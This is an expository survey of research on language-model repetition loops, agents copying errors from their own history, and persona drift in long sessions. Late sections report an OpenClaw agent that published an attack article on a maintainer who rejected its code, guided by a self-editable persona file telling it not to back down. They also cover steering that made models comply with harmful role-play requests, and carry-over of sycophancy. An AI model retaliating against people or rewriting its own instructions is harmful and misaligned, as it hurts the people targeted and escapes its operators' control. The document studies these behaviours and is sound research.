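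If what starts a loop is separate from what sustains it, it should be possible to prevent most loops without changing what sustains them. Liquid AI tried this in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026). The company collected looping responses from an early version of one of its models and found the token that began the first repeat in each. The most common was "the", in 11% of cases, followed by "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". Liquid AI then trained the model to favor other tokens at that position, leaving the rest of its behavior largely unchanged. On hard mathematics and programming problems, the share of looping responses fell from 10.2% to 1.4%.

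The worked example shows why such a small change can have a large effect. If the chance of the first repeat falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and the later chances stay the same, the probability of five copies in a row drops from 0.12 to 0.02.

Some loops vary their wording, so token-by-token copying can't fully explain them. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim loops from "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing the same uncertain fact without settling it. (Liquid AI also uses the term for verbatim loops.) A model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output can also end up alternating between two wordings.

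### Larger and newer models

Most of these figures come from small open models. Duan and colleagues also tested some large commercial models from 2025, using 700 problems, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, chosen to provoke loops. In reasoning mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, compared with 62% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights. Nearly all the loops in the two commercial models were repeated digits. Neither commercial model looped on AIME problems.

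Evidence from 2026 is patchier. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a post on the Cursor programming tool's forum, a user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had written "are" over and over while reasoning. A respondent called this a known issue that had also occurred with DeepSeek and Codex models. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but there are better figures for specialized models. Van Strien reports that in a November 2026 comparison, 19 of 26 text-recognition models got stuck on at least one of 2,165 pages, and the worst got stuck on more than 6%.

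Large general-purpose models evidently loop much less than small ones. It is less clear whether self-reinforcement is weaker in them, because a model that rarely writes the first unwanted copy will rarely loop even if each copy strongly promotes the next. Yan and colleagues found that reinforcement grew with model size, at least in the open models of 2023.

### Temperature as a way out

Raising the temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance, and any one of them can break the loop. If pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, then at temperature T the software draws that token with probability

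pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is just pᵢ. Lower temperatures widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens.

How much this helps depends on how far the loop has gone. Take a sentence of 20 tokens and assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only one other token competes with the loop at each step and that the probabilities no longer change. The average number of further copies is then:

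| Temperature | Early in a loop (0.9 per token) | Late in a loop (0.999 per token) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | about 50,000 |
| 0 | no end | no end |

At temperature 1, a young loop usually breaks before it completes another copy, while an old one can run for pages.

Pipis and colleagues found that looping became less common as temperature rose in every reasoning model they tested, and that it had largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. But Duan and colleagues still saw loops of digits at temperature 1, and Liquid AI reports significant looping at 0.67.

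Common sampling settings can also make a loop impossible to escape. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, it is the only token left to draw. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies for half of the sentences they tested to become locked at every token. Once every token is locked, the loop continues until the text reaches its length limit.

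Without any such cutoff, no position ever locks, but removing it reduced looping less than one might expect. Chen and Wang asked each of two models 360 times for lists, tables and other structured text. With the recommended settings, 59 responses from one model and 54 from the other looped until the limit. Without the cutoff, the counts were 53 and 40 at temperature 0.6, and 24 and 0 at temperature 1.

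A higher temperature can stop the loops, but it doesn't correct the errors that led to them. In one version of the maze puzzle, the trained model needed 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. Pipis and colleagues therefore consider temperature a stopgap when the errors are large. When the errors were small, as in the puzzle with five equally good guesses, the model at temperature 1 was about as quick as its teacher.

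Another remedy is a penalty that lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. A penalty of fixed size only delays the loop, because the odds in favor of the loop can outgrow it. Chen and Wang devised one that grows with every copy, so each repetition makes the next one less likely, the opposite of how the robot's controller treats a habit. When they added it to an existing penalty, the number of responses that looped until the limit fell from 150 in 1,800 to none. However, such penalties suppress repetition that someone wants as well as loops. When users asked for verbatim repetition, both the existing penalty and the combined one cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

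### Reinforcement and recovery

Many loops in real models pass the test of reinforcement, since a sentence is more probable after the model has written it than before. The puzzle experiments show that repetition alone is not enough to infer this, so one has to check the probabilities.

For the test, it matters that the system's own performance adds to the marks, and a looping model adds a copy each time it repeats. Xu and colleagues pasted in the copies themselves, and a copy has the same effect whoever wrote it, so one might object that the model was reacting to text and not to anything it had done. But the robot's swing also came from a training program, and its performance still added to the marks.

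It is less clear whether loops recover after a disturbance. Mahaut and Franzon disturbed their loops by using top-p sampling instead of always taking the most probable token. When the prompt contained only several copies of a phrase, the model mostly continued with that phrase, even with a high threshold. After ordinary text, it usually still fell into repetition, but often with a different phrase.

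The result for the bare copies may show only that the loop is hard to interrupt. Moving the robot took it out of its pattern, whereas a model that gives the next token a probability of 0.999 hardly ever leaves the pattern. Chen and Wang's formula doesn't show whether a model would return to the loop, because it counts copies only up to the first deviation. A closer equivalent of moving the robot would be to insert an unrelated sentence after fifty copies and see whether the model goes back to the old one. The experiments of Yan and colleagues suggest that it might, since repeated tokens reinforced each other even with random words in between. After an interruption, the earlier copies remain in the context window and can still raise the probability of another.

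## Agents that copy their own earlier actions and errors

As an agent works on a task, its context window fills with observations, such as web pages or error messages, each followed by the action the agent took in response. People often use the same layout to show a language model how to do an unfamiliar task. They write a prompt containing a few sample questions, each followed by a good answer for the model to imitate. An agent's history looks much like such a prompt, except that nobody has checked whether the examples are good.

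### Conversational inertia

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of imitation in the model's attention to earlier tokens. They found a diagonal pattern, in which the tenth token of a new reply, for example, attended heavily to tokens around the tenth position in the agent's earlier replies. As the history grew, the share of attention going to those replies rose, while the share going to the environment's messages stayed about the same. Wan and colleagues use the term "conversational inertia" for the tendency to carry on as before.

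An agent's replies usually follow a fixed format, so some of this attention may only help to keep the format consistent. Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this attention makes agents perform worse. Their stronger evidence comes from limiting how much history the agent can read. In eight simulated environments, including a maze and an online shop, they compared three ways of managing the context. The first keeps the full history. The second, a sliding window, keeps only the last six turns. The third lets the history grow to twelve turns, deletes all but the latest turn, and then lets it grow again.

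| Model and environment | Full history | Sliding window | Periodic clearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, average of eight | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, maze | 39.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of eight | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ALFWorld | 62.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |

Periodically clearing Qwen3-8B's history more than doubled its score in the maze. A six-turn window leaves the agent with about the same amount of history on average, but clearing may work better because the agent has only one turn to imitate just after a clearing, while the window always holds six. Adding a summary of the deleted turns did not change Qwen3-8B's average (68.8), which suggests that compaction helps agents partly by removing earlier turns.

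But clearing history also removes useful information. An agent that no longer has a record of which cupboards it has opened may well open them again. GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on the shopping task. Clearing more often also lowered Qwen3-8B's average, which fell to 62.2 when the limit was two turns instead of twelve.

Wan and colleagues also tried to train the inertia away. At various points in a task, they had the model choose one action with its full history and another with only the last few turns. Where the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the short-history action, by minimizing

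−log σ( β log [π(a_short | C) / π₀(a_short | C)] − β log [π(a_long | C) / π₀(a_long | C)] )

Here C is the short history, π is the probability the model in training gives an action, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the short-history action becomes more probable relative to the long-history one. The method doesn't need anyone to judge which action is better, because it assumes that the extra history does more harm than good.

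Training based on this assumption raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history. Diagonal attention fell by more than 10%. The trained model still did much worse with its full history than without it, so the training probably removed only part of the inertia.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model's history contains mistakes. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right.

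If a model's accuracy stayed at p in every turn, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake would be pᵗ. At 99% accuracy, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, fell below an even chance within 15 turns.

One wrong total makes the later totals wrong as well, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added the right number to whatever total it had written before. This accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the text hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues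 call this effect self-conditioning, and making models larger did not eliminate it.

Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could read fewer of its recent turns. This remedy suits the task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, may have weakened its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. They add that the software had deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have worked out each answer from scratch.

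Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 48% of those on ALFWorld, 33% on the shopping task and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are hard to interpret, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the mistake is in its history or because the same weakness produces it each time, as in some of the loops in reasoning models.

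A model can get worse during a long task for other reasons. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 ledger records without reasoning, one record per message. For each record, the model had to write its position in the sequence, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had occurred before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead of giving the sum. Across 20 runs, the model never got the position wrong, and its copying and addition errors did not clearly increase. However, errors in recognizing duplicates became about six times as frequent after step 200.

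Many of those late errors were false alarms, in which the model marked a new code as a duplicate. This happened in 1 of 3,860 cases before step 200 and in 39 of 3,740 after it. The rise also appeared when Serval looked only at stretches with no earlier error of any kind, although these contained few errors. So copying past mistakes probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

Serval then changed one of the counts in the model's own earlier lines, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high about twenty steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within one or two steps. This differs from self-conditioning in the running-sum task, because the model made no new errors after the planted one and kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong number.

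### Does it matter whose history it is?

The wrong totals and the wrong count affected the models even though the errors came from the experimenters. As with pasted copies of a sentence, identical text has the same effect whoever wrote it. A model's own history can have a special effect only if it differs from other histories, for example in its style, its typical mistakes or the label that marks it as the model's.

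In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing a model's earlier replies from 2,973 conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was the same when they repeated "Acknowledged" to match each original reply's length, so the shorter text did not cause it.

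The average gain was small, but scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks. For DeepSeek V3.2, the average across all tasks fell by 0.15. On tasks where answers were either right or wrong, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures.

Li and colleagues also blanked out one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the result, although most edits changed nothing. Some of the improvements were probably due to chance. When they repeated 60 of the edits that had made the most difference, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

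*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often do about as well in real conversations with a reduced history, partly because many follow-up messages contain all the instructions a model needs. Models did worse on mathematics problems spread over several turns, and removing their replies recovered some of the loss. A model's earlier words can evidently lower its performance, but another model's words might have the same effect.

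Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this by changing the model partway through a series of related tasks, such as purchases that had to fit together. They measured features of how each model worked, including the length of its search queries and how often it mentioned checking something. For a model Y that took over from a model X, they calculated

shift = (v_XY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

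where v_X and v_Y are the values of a feature when each model has its own history, and v_XY is the value for Y with X's history. Suppose X's queries average eight words and Y's average four. If Y's queries grow to seven words when it has X's history, the shift is 3/4.

Given a shopping history from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the small model did. The small model mentioned them more often when it was given the large one's history, and its shopping score rose by about 35 points, closing most of the nearly 50-point gap between the two models. Choi and colleagues still found such gains and losses, though smaller ones, when they compared only runs in which the two histories contained the same successes and failures. This suggests that the ways of working in the histories probably affected the models, as well as the better or worse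 results they had to build on.

These models imitated the history even though they wrote out their reasoning. But their history included the reasoning from earlier sessions, whereas the software in the running-sum experiment had deleted earlier reasoning. The models imitated less when Choi and colleagues removed this reasoning at the switch, and also when a summary replaced the history.

If another model's history pulls a model away from its usual way of working, the model's own history may help keep it working that way. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares a model's own history with another model's, not with an empty context.

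Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, did remove the history, though only after a switch between models. They had one coding agent take over from another and kept the edited files the same, so only the record of the earlier work differed. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Switch | With the full record | Without the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 | 79.7 |
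| GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

In both families, the stronger model did worse with the weaker model's record, and the weaker model did better with the stronger model's. So whether another model's history helps or harms depends on what it contains.

An agent may also be less likely to question a mistake in its own turns than the same mistake in a user's message. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which older models noticed an error more often when it appeared as the user's than when it appeared as their own, but they also cite a study by Guey and Bougault that found no effect of authorship.

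### When the history and the world disagree

In the running-sum task, correcting the history removes the error completely because the total exists only in that history. But if an agent has booked the wrong hotel, editing its history doesn't cancel the booking.

Pakhomov and colleagues studied such cases in a task where an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, for example the meals in a weekly plan. They stopped the task at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the history but left the wrong value in the grid, then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next few unfinished entries, which usually included the wrong one, were correct at the end.

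With the history unedited, the figure was 50%. It fell to 44% when Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the mistaken action as if the agent had entered the correct value. A truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

The rewritten version contained the right answer, so it should have helped if the agents were simply copying values from their history. The agents may have assumed the entry was finished and left it alone, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rewriting did even more harm on the other entries. Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why. The note and the rewritten action also differed in ways other than truth, including their position and apparent author.

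A second experiment varied both whether a database change had been made and whether the agent, working in simulated apps, received a success or failure message about it. When the change was missing, agents completed 28% of tasks after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the change was present, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. An agent's history provides information about the world as well as examples to copy, and false information can mislead the agent even if every example looks correct.

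### From imitation to a loop

An agent that imitates any history it receives does not yet have a pattern that sustains itself. The agent must also produce enough of the pattern to keep the imitation going. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its error rate is

e = 0.02 + 0.5f

where f is the share of errors in its history. Experiments with artificial histories measure a relationship of this kind. If the agent writes the history itself, f gradually approaches e, and the two settle where they are equal, at 0.04. Imitation has then doubled the error rate, but the errors don't sustain themselves. After an artificial history in which half the answers were wrong, the agent would at first make errors 27% of the time, and as its own, mostly correct answers accumulated, the rate would drift back toward 4%.

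A bad start would persist only if the error rate e rose more steeply with f over part of the range, so that e and f could also settle at a second, higher value. The agent would then make new errors often enough to keep the proportion of errors in its history at that level.

Wan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing for this. They placed agents at the same point in a maze but gave them different histories of four artificial moves. One history followed a sensible route, and the other went right, left, right, left. The sliding window dropped the artificial moves after six new turns, so for most of the 60-step run, every move in the window was the agent's own. The agents with the back-and-forth history still did far worse over the 60 steps than those with the sensible one, scoring only 3.1.

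The agents had probably copied the artificial moves before those moves disappeared, and then copied the copies, much as the simulated robot's habits can outlast their original nodes. The agents' position in the maze is a less likely explanation, because going back and forth leaves an agent close to where it started, and agents with the other history left that area.

Agents that had the same bad start scored 32.8 with periodic clearing. Each clearing left them with only one move, so they had no back-and-forth to copy.

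## Personas that persist or drift over long sessions

A chatbot usually has a recognizable character, called its persona. Most are polite and cautious, but an operator can ask for something else, such as a sarcastic tutor. A persona might last through a long session because the model copies its own earlier replies, much as agents in a maze can go back and forth for a long time because they copy their own moves.

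Training and instructions can also hold a persona in place. Training gives a chat model its default manner, which returns in every new conversation because it is in the weights. Instructions can change that manner. They are usually in the system prompt, which is text that the software puts ahead of the conversation each time it calls the model. Both work even before the model has written anything in character. Of the three supports, only the model's earlier replies could make a persona self-sustaining, because the model puts them in the context window by performing the persona.

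In ordinary use, all three supports act together. If a model instructed to be sarcastic has given twenty sarcastic replies, a twenty-first is not evidence that the earlier ones had any effect. To find out, researchers have to remove one support and leave the others in place. Persona drift, a change in the character or manner a model shows over a session, is just as ambiguous, because the old persona may have lost a support or the replies may have begun to support a new one.

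### Instructions that lose their influence

Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B, a model from Meta, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a study of how such conversations converge. They suspected that the model's attention to its instructions faded. If a model attended equally to every token, an instruction of s tokens would receive a share

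s / (s + n)

of its attention after n tokens of conversation. For an instruction of 200 tokens, that is half after 200 tokens and 9% after 2,000. Real models don't spread their attention equally, but the conversation still competes with the instruction for it. Li's group proposed reserving a minimum share for the system prompt.

On this account, a model's replies weaken its persona just by adding text, even if every reply is in character. If the persona were self-sustaining, those replies would strengthen it.

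Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried to counter drift by repeating the instructions. They had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. The same models rated the student's symptoms after every four messages. Repeating the full description of the student at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. An instruction that named the specific behaviors the student was showing too much or too little reduced it by 87%, but none of the methods stopped the drift entirely.

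The software removed each inserted text after one reply. Any later benefit had to come through that reply, which stayed in the history as an example of the student in character. But the overall rates combine the corrected replies with the later ones, so they don't show how much one good reply improved the next.

Leins and colleagues left out the default persona and a student with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in both. That finding suggests that models tend to drift toward the manner they learned in training. A persona already close to that manner has little room to drift toward it.

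### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that trained manner in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token as it predicts the next one.

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens in the answers that were, which gave one long list of numbers for each role. They did the same for answers the models gave as themselves.

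The main way in which the roles differed turned out to be how much they resembled the default assistant. Evaluators and reviewers were at one end, close to the assistant itself, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were toward the other. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = a − (1/R) × Σ hᵣ

Here a is the average activation when the model answers as itself, hᵣ is the average for role r, and the sum runs over the R roles that the model fully played. Multiplying a reply's activations by v, number by number, and adding up the products gives the reply's position on the axis. A high value means the model is close to its default persona.

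Adding v to the activations while the models wrote made them less likely to go along with harmful requests that came with a role to play. Subtracting it made them more likely to take on another identity. For example, when told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen, but after the subtraction it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

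The axis also affected versions of Gemma and Llama that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, promoting helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. The default persona therefore seems to draw on characters the model had already learned from its training text.

Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. One of three other AI systems played the user, and there was no system prompt. In coding and writing, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the assistant's usual range. When the user worked through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI, the models moved well away from that range. This happened in all three models, whichever system played the user.

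### The latest message or the earlier replies

Steady movement along the axis could occur because each reply pushes the next one further, or because users ask increasingly personal questions. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into numbers that represent its meaning, and tested how well these predicted the reply's position on the axis. The numbers explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message, and less on where the model was before.

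The first figure supports this conclusion. The second is hard to interpret. Suppose the position depended on the latest message and nothing else. The movement between two replies would then depend equally on the latest message and the one before it, and the latest message would explain a share

(1 − ρ) / 2

of the variation in movement, where ρ is the correlation between the positions of successive replies. Users tend to stay on a subject, so ρ could easily be 0.8, and the share would be 10%. But some carry-over from reply to reply could produce the same figure.

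The user's messages also respond to what the model has just written. If a model speculates about its inner life, the user may well ask for more. A model's replies could therefore sustain a persona by influencing what the user writes next, even if the model reacted only to the user's latest message.

A cleaner test would put the same message after different earlier replies. Lu and colleagues came close to this with Qwen. In the first turn they asked it to play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, and in the second they made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But the request to play the role was still in the context window and may have affected both replies.

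Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, met a similar difficulty with narrower kinds of behavior. They asked models series of questions and recorded whether a behavior, such as refusing to answer, carried over from one turn to the next. Their measure is

P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)

which equals 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. On one set of risky questions, the average for three open models was 0.90 + 0.67, or 1.57. They refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The figure was between 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and about 1.12 for false answers to factual questions.

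But Simhi and colleagues had grouped similar questions together, and a model without any memory would also tend to refuse two similar questions in a row. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits either explanation.

### Persona drift in real coding sessions

Simulated conversations of 15 turns are short compared with coding-agent sessions. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest session had 2,484 user turns. The software had compacted the context at least once in 42 of the sessions.

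Asking an agent about itself in the middle of its work would change the session, so Ding and colleagues copied the session up to a certain point, asked the copy the question and then discarded it. Of their 25 questions, they relied mainly on five about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, a model typically answers that it has no personal preferences. After a long session, it may choose Python and praise its fast feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant).

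Long text can affect a model whatever it contains, so each question also went to a copy in which meaningless filler replaced the session, with the same length and the same number of turns. The drift gap is

Δ = score after filler − score after the real session

averaged over the questions. Ding and colleagues first took one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and measured the gap in 23 models from ten organizations, nearly all of them at 12 points in the session. It was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83 and GPT-5 one of 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed essentially none. The models still gave the right names for themselves, and their answers to factual questions such as 7 times 8 did not change.

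The session also affected behavior that can be measured without a judge. Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models to reply with a single command and no introduction. The typical answer was two to eight times as long after the session as after filler, and the models broke the requested format more often.

The result across all 57 sessions is less secure. With Claude Sonnet 5 answering the questions, the average gap was only 0.165. When models from five families acted as judges, their averages ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, but they agreed on which models drifted more. Drift has not disappeared in newer models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap so far, 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

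### Drift that does not build up

If a model's own replies were gradually creating a new persona, the gap should grow as they accumulate. Ding and colleagues looked closely at the start of the long session in four Claude models:

| Agent steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
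| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one step, when the session contained hardly any replies. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 took a little longer, and after 25 steps the gaps grew slowly if at all. In the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. Most of these measurements used only about 30,000 characters of each session, which could hide a slow build-up, but the pattern was the same when the models read the sessions without this limit.

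Compaction made no difference on average, with the gap changing by −0.03 across 169 compactions. The cause of the drift evidently either survives when a summary replaces the original wording or returns quickly once the work resumes.

The most informative control replaced the session with a shuffled version of itself or with someone else's session. Both shifted the model's manner as much as the real session did, to within 0.02 points. So the drift doesn't depend on what happened in a particular session or in what order. It seems to be a reaction to coding work in general.

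Most of the change from a fresh chat apparently comes with any long text. The average drop was 0.68 compared with an empty context window, about four times the drop compared with filler.

The replies could still matter even if another agent wrote them. A model may imitate the informal tone of those replies as readily as that of its own, and its new replies would then give it more examples to imitate. But all 23 models in the main comparison read replies that Claude had written in a session, and Ding and colleagues note that they have not tested drift from each model's own replies.

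### Reversing the drift

The drift was easy to undo. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange before the question. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and gave an example of a bare one-line answer. They compared this with other insertions in ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5:

| Text inserted | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An exchange about note headings, unit conversions or short lists | 1.90 to 2.16 |
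| The reminder with the example | 2.91 |
| The reminder twice, before and after the session, without the example | 2.99 |

Even an exchange about unit conversions undid part of the drift, perhaps because it interrupted the tone of the session. The reminder undid much more of it, but it also nearly told the model how to answer a question about its favorite language.

The reminder's effect lasted for at least 100 further messages. The drifted manner didn't come back, although a self-sustaining manner should tend to, as the simulated robot returned to its swing. This isn't quite a test of recovery, because the further messages came from the recorded session and the reminder stayed in the context window.

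### Persona files

An agent that works for months needs a persona that outlasts its sessions, so some systems keep one in files. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and a schedule of tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes its files as of February 2026. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and limits, IDENTITY.md holds its name and self-description, and MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions worth keeping. OpenClaw puts these files into the context window on every turn, but includes MEMORY.md only in private sessions. Before a compaction, it also prompts the agent to save anything important.

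The agent can edit all of these files. In principle, this creates a feedback loop in which the agent acts in character, writes down what it has learned about itself, and reads the new description on the next turn. But a file that nobody edits keeps supplying the same persona whether or not the agent acts in character, much as a system prompt does.

Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes a similar system in which the software automatically adds every exchange to MEMORY.md. Menon argues that an agent could then lose either SOUL.md or MEMORY.md and keep something of its identity, since the memories might help reconstruct a lost SOUL.md. That would be a kind of recovery from the persona's own traces, but it is a design idea, not a measured result.

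### An agent that lost its instructions

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, lost its persona's instructions but kept its history. It suddenly answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to faulty software, which sent the persona's instructions when a session began but not when it resumed.

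Fraile Navarro first suspected the automated checks that OpenClaw runs at intervals. The software asks the agent whether anything needs attention, and the agent usually answers with a fixed phrase. A long run of these exchanges might have displaced the persona. To test this, Fraile Navarro varied both the instructions and the history:

| Persona instructions | History before the user's message | Agent treated Paul as someone else |
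| --- | --- | --- |
| On every turn | 1 to 15 automated checks | 0 of 20 sessions |
| First turn only | 1 automated check | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 automated checks | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | A conversation with a person, in character | 0 of 20 |

The persona never failed when the instructions were in place. Without them, one check nearly always caused some kind of failure. Further checks did not make failure more likely, so repetition wasn't building up a competing persona.

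The last row is the best evidence here that earlier conversation in a persona can help sustain it. After speaking as Paul in a conversation, the agent kept the persona for at least one reply without the instructions that had set it up. It is unclear whether this was due to the agent's own replies or the person's messages, because the person had also been treating the agent as Paul. Altering only the agent's replies, as Li and colleagues did with other conversations, could help separate the two.

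The persona may also have been weaker than it looked. In another experiment, agents without instructions answered a message normally as long as it didn't mention Paul. But all ten said they were Claude when asked directly.

Once the persona had failed, the conversation history rarely brought it back. When the user objected, ordinary conversation resumed in 13 of 37 sessions. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. Restoring the instructions worked in all 10 sessions. These results cover only one persona in one model, but there the instructions clearly did far more to sustain the persona than the history did. Without the instructions, the agent mostly fell back on what it had learned in training.

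### Agents that edit their own persona

If an agent rewrites SOUL.md, its behavior can change its instructions. Such edits might strengthen a persona over time. For example, a slightly combative agent might describe itself as combative and then become more so.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a case where this may have happened. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who writes the blog, rejected the code, and the agent published a long article attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and shared its SOUL.md file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. It ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was.

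Shambaugh could not determine who wrote the combative lines. Some had spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI writing. The operator said they gave very little guidance and did not know when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added to the file. Shambaugh thinks that, most likely, the operator wrote several lines and the agent added others, but gives a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

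Even a complete record of self-edits might not show that the persona strengthened itself. Shambaugh describes the possible drift as a random walk, which can carry an agent far from its starting point without any edit making the next one more likely to go in the same direction. For the persona to reinforce itself, a combative edit would have to lead to combative behavior, which would then have to make another combative edit more likely. One could test this by running two identical agents for some weeks, restoring the original file in one after each edit, and comparing their later edits.

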